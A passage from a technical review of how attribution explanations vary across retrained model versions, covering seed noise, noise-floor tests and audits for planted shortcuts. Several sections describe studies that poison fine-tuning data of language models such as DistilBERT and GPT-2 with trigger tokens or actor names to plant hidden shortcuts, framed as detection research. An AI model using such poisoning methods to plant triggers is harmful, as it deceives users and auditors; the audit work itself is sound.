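| Adult | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Seizure | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Warfarin | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 67% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 76% |

On the Seizure data, two models' gradients for one patient were hardly more alike than one model's gradients for two patients. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing photos, gradients were less alike for the same photo in two models (structural similarity of 0.25) than for different photos in one model (0.50). Accuracy did not reflect these differences. On Taiwanese Credit, it averaged 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

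These are gradients on single inputs, so they measure sensitivity, and averages over many inputs could be steadier. Some of the disagreement also comes from models that predict different labels. On German Credit, the 24 models did not all predict the same label for 57% of the test inputs, compared with 4% to 10% on the other datasets. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids this problem. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, 200 times with different seeds, keeps only models whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and explains only texts that all the remaining models label the same way.

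*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats the instability as a reason to build explanations into the model, using one list of concepts shared by every training run. Attributions from two runs would then refer to the same concepts, but their values could still differ because the runs would produce different parameters.

### Correlated features trade places

Averaging over inputs does not remove the problem when two features carry nearly the same information, because a model can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the attributions in each model, a stable one is the same for every retrained model, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. Suppose feature j has the larger attribution after one training run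 and feature k has the larger after another. A complete and stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

How often a change of seed reorders the features depends on the set-up. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, on the same training data with different seeds. They ranked the features by average absolute Shapley attribution on one fixed test set and counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. By this measure, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. The counts match the Breast Cancer dataset, whose features form 435 pairs. When the split into training and test data also changed with each seed, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. A noise floor measured that way would be too high for an audit with a fixed probe set. The 23% figure can also vary, since only 67 pairs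 were unstable in a similar comparison in the same paper.

The seed affects these models only because each tree trains on a random 80% of the rows. Without random sampling of rows or columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. A noise floor of zero from such a model would be as uninformative as Delta-Audit's comparisons of identical functions. Training on different random subsets of the data is a better test in that case, and it made 45 pairs unstable.

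Correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. In the runs with varying splits, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places 48% of the time, while "mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 and swapped 2% of the time. The second pair differ clearly in importance. If the gap between two features' attributions varies roughly normally across seeds, the chance that one retrained model reverses their usual order is

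Φ(−average gap / standard deviation of the gap),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives a 16% chance. After an update, a swap between two features this close is weak evidence of anything, and it is safer to add up the attributions of a correlated group and compare the totals.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many retrained models. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. On Breast Cancer, the perimeter and area features still swapped 30% of the time with 25 models, but never with 50. There were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was probably identical, which would guarantee that result.

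An order can also pass their test for trustworthiness even though single retrained models often reverse it. The test divides the average gap by its standard error and treats the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. With 25 models, 1.96 standard errors are only 0.39 standard deviations, and by the formula above, a single retrained model would reverse an order at this threshold about 35% of the time. The test can establish which feature matters more on average, but an auditor who has one copy of each version needs to know how much single models vary.

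### Attribution methods have preferences of their own

Part of the noise comes from the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the models performed at chance. The highest-scoring token should have appeared equally often in every position, but it didn't. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the distribution for BERT's plain gradients was 0.39 to 0.53 away from an even spread, depending on the dataset. Integrated Gradients was closer to even, at 0.11 to 0.23. The methods also gave higher scores to particular words and punctuation marks.

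Subtraction cancels a preference only if it is the same in both versions, and Kamp and colleagues found that it varied with the seed. Between two seeds, the average distance over positions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, far more than random picks would produce. A distance of 0.26 corresponds to a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.047 nats, close to the 0.050 in the invented safety-training example earlier, even though no model here had learned anything.

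The distances between seeds were smaller, from 0.03 to 0.15, on a real task, recognising causal statements. Part of the improvement comes from counting three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions. This coarser grouping lowers the noise floor but loses detail.

Older work examines the opposite fault, attributions that barely change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced much the same picture. Such a method would have a low noise floor but would also miss real updates. Later researchers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that its results depend on the task, and Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomising the top layers preserves much of the pattern of activation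 sizes, which can keep the pictures similar. When comparing versions, it therefore helps to check that a profile changes after a model change known to matter, as well as that it stays stable after a change of seed.

### More inputs do not remove seed noise

It is tempting to treat the probe set as the sample and run an ordinary significance test across its inputs. That test answers the wrong question. Let D be the average delta-attribution of one word between two retrained copies of a model, over n inputs. Its variance has roughly two parts:

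Var(D) = σ²(seed) + σ²(input) / n

The first part comes from the two training runs. Each run tends to give the word more or less weight on every input, so averaging over inputs does not remove this tendency. The second part comes from the choice of inputs and shrinks as n grows.

As an invented example, suppose the delta-attribution varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.4, and retraining alone typically moves the word's average by 0.03. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.04, so a shift of 0.03 is not statistically significant. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.004, and the same shift is 7.5 standard errors from zero. The test correctly detects a difference between the two models, but changing the seed alone typically produces a difference this large.

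Approximate attribution methods add a third kind of noise, which more computation does reduce. Using a version of SHAP that relies on sampling, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 small neural networks. To see how much of this came from the sampling, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. They found that 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background cases per run and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

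### Measuring the noise floor

The unit that needs repeating is the training run. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the probe set, baseline, target score and grouping, and choose one distance between profiles, before looking at the update.
2. Retrain the old version several times with new seeds and nothing else changed, and compute a profile for each copy.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of profiles, including the update's.
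4. Average each model's distances to all the others, and see where the update's average falls.

The fourth step ranks whole models because the pairwise distances are not independent. Twenty models give 190 distances, but each model appears in 19 of them, so one odd training run produces 19 large values. If the updated model has a larger average distance than all K old-version models, the p-value is 1/(K + 1), which is the smallest this test can give.

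In an invented example, a developer updates a classifier that marks customer messages as urgent. The developer has 20 copies of the old version, including the one in use, which differ only in their random seed. Each copy's profile is the share of attribution that each of 200 common words receives across 500 messages, and the distance between two profiles is their Jensen-Shannon divergence. The 190 distances between old copies have a median of 0.020 and a maximum of 0.041. The update is 0.031 from the copy in use, which is within the range between old copies, so that comparison alone would have missed the change. But the update's average distance to all 20 old copies is 0.046, while the old copies' averages range from 0.019 to 0.028. The update has the largest of the 21 averages, which gives a p-value of 0.048.

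The developer can then test which words changed. Testing each of 200 words at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.00025, but a rank-based p-value can get that low only with at least 3,999 old copies. Comparing each model's largest deviation works better here. For each of the 21 models, the developer computes how many standard deviations each word's share lies from its average in the other 20, and records the largest value. Suppose the old copies' largest values range from 2.9 to 5.1, and in the update "refund" deviates by 7.4 and "lawyer" by 3.4. Only "refund" deviates by more than the old copies' largest values. A deviation of 3.4 would have a p-value of about 0.003 if "lawyer" were the only word tested, but most old copies have some word that deviates about as much. This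 method accounts for correlation between words, and it also works for image regions.

Retraining both versions gives a permutation test more statistical power for the same number of runs. Ten copies, five of each version, can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. With nine old copies and one new one, the smallest possible p-value is 10%. But retraining both versions also means the test compares two ways of training, and the copy about to be released may be unusual among copies trained the same way.

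If the update is a fine-tune, retraining the old version from scratch sets the floor too high. The new version inherits the old one's weights and most of its quirks, so the two should be closer than two independent runs. Black and colleagues' results are consistent with this: leaving out one training example changed the gradients much less than a new seed did. It makes more sense to repeat only the fine-tuning, from the same starting weights. But any fine-tuning changes a profile somewhat, so isolating the effect of suspect data requires a placebo fine-tune.

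### When retraining is not an option

Outsiders cannot retrain a model they can reach only through a company's servers, and even its developer may not be able to afford to. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses repeated measurement alone, deleting one sentence of a prompt at a time and recording how the model's answer to a yes-or-no question shifts. Across pairs of different models, the median squared correlation between these shifts, or attributions, is 0.451.

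The study ran each model five times to estimate an upper limit on agreement. If each measurement is a repeatable signal plus independent noise, the squared correlation between two models cannot exceed the product of their run-to-run correlations. These were 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so the limit for that pair is 0.913. Two versions with similar noise could therefore have a squared correlation of 0.90 without any real difference between them.

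The paper estimates a lower limit for agreement by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, using prompts where the models gave the same answer. Shuffling removes any link between the attributions and the sentences' content, but median agreement is still 0.175. Most of this comes from the question, because deleting it moves every model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement is 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. An overall agreement score can therefore make two versions look more alike than they are, so it is better to score the passage separately.

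These limits do not include seed noise, because repeated runs use the same trained model. Five open models reproduced their attributions exactly, but retraining them with a new seed could still have changed those attributions a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also gave identical results in all five runs, but they correlated at only 0.925 with results from two months earlier. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes the gap to a change in the hosted model. Repeated runs can reveal such a change, but they cannot show whether it is larger than the change a new seed would cause.

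A developer with access to the weights has better options. Repeating only the last stage of training takes far less compute than repeating all of it, and measures the noise from that stage. Retraining a smaller model from the same family takes even less, but its noise floor may not apply to the larger model, because the results above vary so much between datasets and kinds of model. Saved checkpoints from late in one training run share most of their history, so the differences between them probably understate the noise.

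Adding random noise to the weights is the substitute for retraining that takes the least compute, but it can badly overstate the floor. Caraker and colleagues tried it on DistilBERT, a small language model, using attention scores as a rough stand-in for attributions. Among ten noisy copies, 88% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. Among five copies fine-tuned with different seeds, only 14.5% were, even though a pair counted as unstable if just one copy differed. The added noise was about 20 times as large as the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, so anyone using this method should first match the size of the noise to the weight changes in a real training run. Without an estimate of the floor, an auditor can still report how far the profile moved and check the result with deletion tests, but has no basis for saying that the move exceeds chance.

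## Planted shortcuts in fine-tuned classifiers

A test of attribution profiles needs a measure of how much they vary by chance and an update that should change them in a known place. Delta-Audit lacked such an update. Researchers create one by planting a shortcut. They add a cue that correlates with one label to the training data, train a model on that data, and check whether the attributions shift to the cue. Text is the simplest case because the cue can be a single token.

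### A token added to most of the training data

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five passes through the training data. The two tasks were judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answered a question (QNLI). For the versions with a planted shortcut, Dhayalkar put a made-up token in front of 80% of the training examples, using a different token for each label, and added no tokens to the validation examples.

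Two statistics follow the attributions over time. Both use gradient times input for the correct label and turn the absolute scores into shares. Explanation drift compares consecutive epochs on 500 fixed validation examples:

Dₜ = average over inputs of [1 − ρ(shares after epoch t, shares after epoch t − 1)]

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, so drift is 0 if the tokens keep their order and 1 if the two orders are unrelated. The other statistic is the share of attribution on the planted token, averaged over 200 training examples that contain it.

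Drift dropped early and then stayed low. Dhayalkar defines the stabilisation point as the first epoch where the average drift of that epoch and the next is at or below the run's median drift. This point came at epoch 3 in every run, for both models, both tasks and all three seeds, with and without the planted token. The agreement follows from the rule rather than from a regularity in fine-tuning.

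Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. Epoch 3 is then always the first to qualify, because its average equals the median, while epoch 2's average, (D₂ + D₃)/2, is above it. Drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 give epoch 3. So do drifts of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, even though the token orders before and after the last epoch would still correlate at only 0.4. The drifts need not fall steadily for this result, as long as D₂ is the largest and D₃ is not the smallest. With steadily falling drift, a nine-epoch run would "stabilise" at epoch 5. A threshold set in advance, for instance from the noise floor, would avoid this.

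The table gives accuracy on the clean validation examples, in percent.

| Model and task | Clean training, peak | Planted token, epoch 3 | Planted token, peak | Loss at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.21 | 88.03 | 89.87 | 1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.91 | 83.51 | 84.56 | 4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.09 | 89.68 | 90.63 | 1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.39 | 88.55 | 88.82 | 2.57 |

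The planted token's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3 while accuracy stayed high, and Dhayalkar concludes that attributions can reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not. This is true for someone who sees only the planted run, but comparing it with the clean run shows that accuracy fell. For DistilBERT on QNLI, the drop is about 20 times the standard deviation across seeds, so accuracy would also have revealed a change there, though it would not have identified the token.

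Only the token's share of attribution identifies the shortcut. Drift is measured on examples that do not contain the token, so it can reflect only side effects on other words. But computing the share requires already knowing which token to look for. The share also needs a comparison, because a token at the start of a text may receive some attribution even when it is not a shortcut. A placebo fine-tune, with the same tokens assigned to examples at random, would show how much. A decline in the share after its peak does not prove that the model relied on the token less, because gradient times input assigns no attribution where the score has levelled off.

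### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a subtler shortcut than a made-up token in 80% of the data. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify film reviews, and planted the names of two actors in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

The model averaged 77% accuracy on test reviews with their original names, which did not suggest a problem. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the opposing actor. When only 0.1% contained a name, and only 80% of those had the matching label, the opposing name still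 lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied how the names affect the prediction by looking at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a random name, then swapped the outputs of individual components between the two runs. The difference between the scores for "negative" and "positive" depended mostly on a few heads in the late layers, which took information from the name and shifted the prediction towards a label.

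Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), is built on this finding. It selects the heads with a large effect on the label and gives token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ over selected heads of Aᵢ × LDᵢ

where Aᵢ is the attention that the head pays to token i from the last position in the prompt, and LDᵢ is how far the head would move the label difference if it read only that token. A head that pays half its attention to a name, and would move the difference by 4 from the name alone, contributes 2.

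The comparison used two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the planted "negative" name and one with a random name. HTA separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. It was also compared with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. Planted names outscored random ones about as often with HTA as with LIME, but HTA's average scores for the two kinds were further apart relative to their spread. HTA needs one forward pass for this, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

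The researchers switched off the heads to test whether they cause the errors, which high scores alone would not prove. Opposing names then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is much better evidence than an attribution score, and researchers can run the same experiment on two versions of a model.

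If HTA were used to compare versions, selecting heads separately for each version would account for part of the difference in scores, so it would be safer to score both versions on every head selected in either. HTA also tends to credit the end of a phrase. In the rating "4/10", it gives more credit to "10" than to "4" because the verdict is clear only at "10", and it can credit a full stop for the whole sentence before it. Adding up scores by phrase reduces the problem in phrases such as "4/10", but not the problem with full stops.

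### Profiles of image regions

Shortcuts in images may have no visible form. A neural network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, though clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in the training data are men, the network may use those features to diagnose the disease. Looking at attribution maps one by one is unlikely to expose this shortcut.

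In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) designed OSCAR, a six-step method for this case.

1. Train two models to compare with the audited one. The baseline learns the same task from data balanced by sex, and the attribute model learns to predict sex from those balanced data.
2. Compute an attribution map for each model on every test image. The main experiments use Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late network layer by their average gradients and gives a coarse heat map.
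3. Divide the images into regions, such as square blocks or the 95 areas of a brain atlas, and rank the regions of each map by mean attribution.
4. Take each region's median rank over all test images. These medians are the model's profile.
5. Compute the partial correlation between the audited model's profile and the attribute model's, given the baseline's.
6. Test the result by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, and estimate its uncertainty by redrawing the test images 10,000 times with replacement.

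The fifth step matters most. Two models that look at faces will both rank the face above the background, so their profiles correlate whether or not either uses gender. OSCAR therefore predicts both profiles from the baseline's by linear regression and correlates what is left over. If r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, A the audited model, S the attribute model and B the baseline, the result equals

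(r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

If the audited model and the attribute model have an ordinary correlation of 0.8, their partial correlation depends on how strongly each correlates with the baseline. It is 0.76 if those correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, but 0.15 if they are 0.9 and 0.85, because the baseline then accounts for nearly all of the similarity.

Achara and colleagues made the audited models heavily biased by skewing the training data by sex. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the task was to recognise blond hair. The training set held 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, nearly all the training images with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) came from women and nearly all those without it from men. In ADNI, a set of brain scans, most of the Alzheimer's scans came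 from men and most of the healthy ones from women.

| Dataset | Network | Partial correlation, range over ways of dividing the image |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| CheXpert | InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| ADNI | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 (atlas only) |

To test whether high values were specific to biased models, the researchers increased the share of examples that break the pattern, such as blond men, in steps up to 40% of the training data. As the data became more balanced, the partial correlation fell, and accuracy rose in the group the model classified least accurately. The correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA. This is the best evidence for OSCAR because it shows that the statistic changes with the strength of a known cause.

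The negative values are harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues read them as a sign that, after accounting for the baseline, the model now ranks regions in the opposite order to the gender classifier. But as the training data approach balance, the audited model resembles the baseline more closely, and because correlation ignores the size of the remaining differences, even tiny ones may correlate strongly in either direction. Running OSCAR on a second balanced model, trained with a new seed, would show what values arise without any shortcut.

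Another weakness is that OSCAR's p-values are probably too small. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 positions, and OSCAR stretches that map to full size before dividing it into blocks. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the significance test shuffles 196 regions as if they were independent, although they come from only 49 values. The partial correlations seem more stable, since retraining all three models on CelebA with new seeds barely changed them. Coarse regions and median ranks appear to remove much of the seed noise that affects single maps.

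Worst-group accuracy is a simpler way to detect these shortcuts. The biased ResNet50 on CelebA classified only 21% of its worst-served group correctly. OSCAR also helps locate the shortcuts, because each region's contribution to the partial correlation can be mapped. On CelebA the map highlights the lower face. Achara and colleagues tested the map by weakening the regions linked to gender and strengthening those linked to the task, just before the network's final pooling step. Worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for ResNet50 and from 17% to 38% for InceptionV3. With shuffled maps, it averaged 21% and 27%, respectively. On CheXpert, where the cues seem to be spread over the whole image, the correct map hardly helped.

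In a version audit, the old version could replace the baseline. The partial correlation would then measure whether the update moved the profile towards the regions that reveal sex, excluding any reliance on those regions that the old version already had.

### Present in the activations or used for the prediction

A common alternative is to look for the attribute, here sex or gender, inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. Linear probes are unrelated to the probe set. The table gives the AUCs (0.5 is chance) of the probes that Achara and colleagues trained on the last layer before the output.

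| Dataset and network | Biased model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, 3D ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

On CelebA, the probe barely distinguishes a model that depends on gender from one trained not to. It measures whether the information is present, and a model can contain information it does not use. For example, if one number in the last layer tracks hair colour and another tracks gender, a classifier that gives the second number a weight of zero does not use it, but a probe can still read gender perfectly. These networks also started from weights trained on a large general photo collection, which probably gave them features that reveal gender before any training on CelebA labels.

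The contrast is weaker in other cases. For InceptionV3 on CheXpert, the AUC fell at every step as the data became more balanced, so a probe run on both versions would have detected a change. But it would be hard to set one threshold for every network, because a balanced model scores 0.97 on one dataset and a biased model scores 0.79 on another.

Achara and colleagues tested more directly whether the biased models use sex to classify, by removing the direction that encodes it from the models' activations. This did not affect classification. The models' worst-group accuracy indicates that they do use sex, so the removal test alone would be misleading. The information may lie along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough of it behind.

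### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning lacks the known answer that a planted shortcut provides, which makes it hard even to agree on how much a profile has changed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the output layer for the first ten epochs, then fine-tuned the whole network for the next ten. They compared attribution maps from epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, to keep corrected mistakes out of the comparison.

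The attribution maps came from two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a layer by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ combines higher-order gradients into one weight per channel. The main statistic, overlap, compares the regions where each epoch's map exceeds 20% of its maximum. It is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover together. The table also lists the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, and the Pearson correlation between the maps.

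| Network | F1, epoch 8 | F1, epoch 19 | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a model's explanations shouldn't be called stable without naming the attribution method. That advice is sound, but the reversal depends heavily on how they weight the classes. Their averages give rare classes more weight, so the 141 tuberculosis images in the test set account for 53% of the result. Without this weighting, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019.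 Within individual classes, the two networks switch order between the two methods only for pneumonia.

The choice of statistic matters at least as much. Under both methods, ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap and the most stable by correlation. A high overlap may only mean that the maps cover most of the image. Two unrelated maps that each cover a random 90% of the pixels have an expected overlap of about 0.81/0.99, or 0.82, which is higher than any in the table. Reporting the covered area would show whether an overlap of 0.777 is impressive.

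DenseNet201 is the only model whose maps changed while its scores barely moved. InceptionV3 became a much better classifier between the two epochs, so changes in its maps are to be expected. Fine-tuning was not repeated with other seeds, so it is also unclear how much of these changes would recur.

Averaging over classes can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the hospital. For one network, the average concentration of attribution on the chest barely changed at the new sites. Within individual findings, however, it fell for five of six at one site and four of ten at the other, and rose for none. Differences in the mix of cases had cancelled out these drops in the average. For a vision transformer, concentration rose for some findings and fell for others. Like the earlier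 research on production monitoring, the study concludes that a shift alone does not show that decisions have become less reliable. In a version audit with a fixed probe set, the mix of cases cannot change, but opposite shifts in different classes can still cancel, so it is worth computing a profile for each class.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that successful detection depends mostly on this knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photos. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time.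 They counted a model as normal only if this figure was below 10%.

They then compared the attribution maps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The table shows their results for Integrated Gradients and the hospital tag. The "ideal map" assigns attribution only to the tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
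| Normal model, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, no tag in the image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the method finds the tag when it is in the picture. The second row shows that, on dog photos, maps from a model that ignores the tag match the ideal almost as well as maps from a model that depends on it, so an auditor who saw only the new version's map could easily raise a false alarm. Comparing it with the old version's map helps because attribution that the tag receives in both versions largely cancels out.

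The third row covers the unsuspecting auditor, whose test images do not contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor to the shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, though, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so at 0.35 the two models' maps did differ. But a new seed alone can produce a difference this large, as it did for Black and colleagues' clothing photos. Without the same measurement for two normal models, the 0.35 could be due to either the shortcut or seed noise.

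A blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew it was there. In a study with 200 participants, people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a model for use. For shortcut models, the median was 4 with no explanations and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not the participants had been told about possible shortcuts. A lower score is better for a flawed model, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and who saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

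Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain the information even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without, all from different starting weights, on small images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single Integrated Gradients map whether the model behind it had been trained with the cue, and tested it on maps from 60 models it had not seen.

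For images that lacked the cue and came from classes that had never carried it, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% of the time on the other (chance is 50%). Seed noise cannot explain this, because the models varied in their starting weights. A shortcut can evidently leave a trace in the attributions for images unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise structural similarity as a measure. In a simulation, they compared maps from shortcut models with maps from clean models, first using maps that identified the cue perfectly and then using maps of pure noise. The similarity was 0.991 in one case and 0.996 in the other, so the statistic barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

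This answers only part of the objection. The classifier learned from 70 models that contained the same cue it later had to detect. An auditor who could assemble such a collection would already suspect that cue. A fairer test would train the classifier on models that rely on tags and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that rely on blur.

OSCAR still requires some prior knowledge, though less. Auditors don't have to specify where the evidence of sex lies in a brain scan or what it looks like, but they do have to consider sex as a possible shortcut and have it recorded for the training images. The same audit would not reveal a shortcut based on the scanner's manufacturer unless another model learned to predict the manufacturer. Hospitals could repeat the procedure for every attribute they record, leaving only unrecorded attributes unchecked.

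For text, an open-ended search is more practical, because words can be counted. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took the three tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores in each training example, pooled them, and measured how strongly each word goes with each label:

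LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log[p(label | word) / p(label)]

The probabilities are frequencies among the pooled tokens. The words most closely tied to "contradiction" were "not", "no" and "never", a well-known shortcut in this kind of data that the procedure found without it being specified in advance. But the top word for "entailment" was "the". The measure favours common words. A person also still has to decide which listed words are shortcuts and which are legitimate evidence, since "not" often does signal a contradiction.

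With two versions, the auditor can narrow the search by running both on a sample of the fine-tuning data, which must contain any planted cue, and ranking words by average delta-attribution rather than by attribution in the new version alone. Words that mattered equally before the update would score near zero, while Dhayalkar's made-up tokens or the names of the two actors should move towards the top. A placebo fine-tune would help to separate cues peculiar to the suspect data from words that any training on film reviews would make more important. However, a name planted in 0.3% of reviews would appear about three times in a random sample of 1,000, too rarely for a reliable average, so rare words need a larger sample or one chosen to include them.

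## Instruction tuning and the parts of a prompt a language model relies on

A classifier gives one label, so each word of its input gets one attribution. A language model writes its response token by token, and each response token has its own attributions, so a 100-token prompt and a 200-token response produce 20,000 scores for the prompt alone. To compare two versions, an analyst has to decide which response tokens to explain, how to combine their scores and which version's response to use. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a base model (one trained only to continue text) on requests paired with good responses. The base and tuned models usually write very different text, so these decisions matter especially when comparing them.

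### Combining scores across a response

One option is to treat the whole response Y as a single output and attribute its log-probability given the prompt X:

log p(Y | X) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the approach in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) gives the sum of the response tokens' separate attributions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages attributions of each token's logit and discards those that fall on generated tokens. With both approaches, tokens that hardly depend on the prompt, such as the second half of a name, add noise, and a long response contains many of them.

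Another option is to explain a single decisive token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the earliest token where a response goes wrong and attribute the difference between its logit and the logit of a better alternative. They accept an alternative only if substituting it corrects the response. Only about a fifth of 926 failures met their criteria, and they conclude that the method is informative for only some failures. In a version audit, the first token where the two versions' responses differ would be a natural one to explain.

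As before, the words already generated should stay in the input but receive no score. In an example from Nguyen, a model translates "The dog is black" into French, and most of the attribution for "noir" falls on "Le chien est". When only the prompt is scored, the attribution concentrates on "black".

The choice of response has the largest consequences for a comparison. Let r be the share of attribution on the instruction, and let Y_A and Y_B be the responses of versions A and B. If each version is scored on its own response, the difference has two parts:

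r_B(Y_B) − r_A(Y_A) = [r_B(Y_A) − r_A(Y_A)] + [r_B(Y_B) − r_B(Y_A)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the text stays fixed, and the second is the effect of then changing the text. In an invented example, r_A(Y_A) is 30%, r_B(Y_A) is 34% and r_B(Y_B) is 50%. The instruction's share rises by 20 percentage points, but only 4 of them remain when both versions score Y_A. Fixing Y_B instead could give a different figure, so scoring both responses with both versions is safest. Fixing the response also has a drawback, because a base model may give a polished answer a tiny probability, and its attributions then explain text it would almost never write.

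### Instruction words in LLaMA and Vicuna

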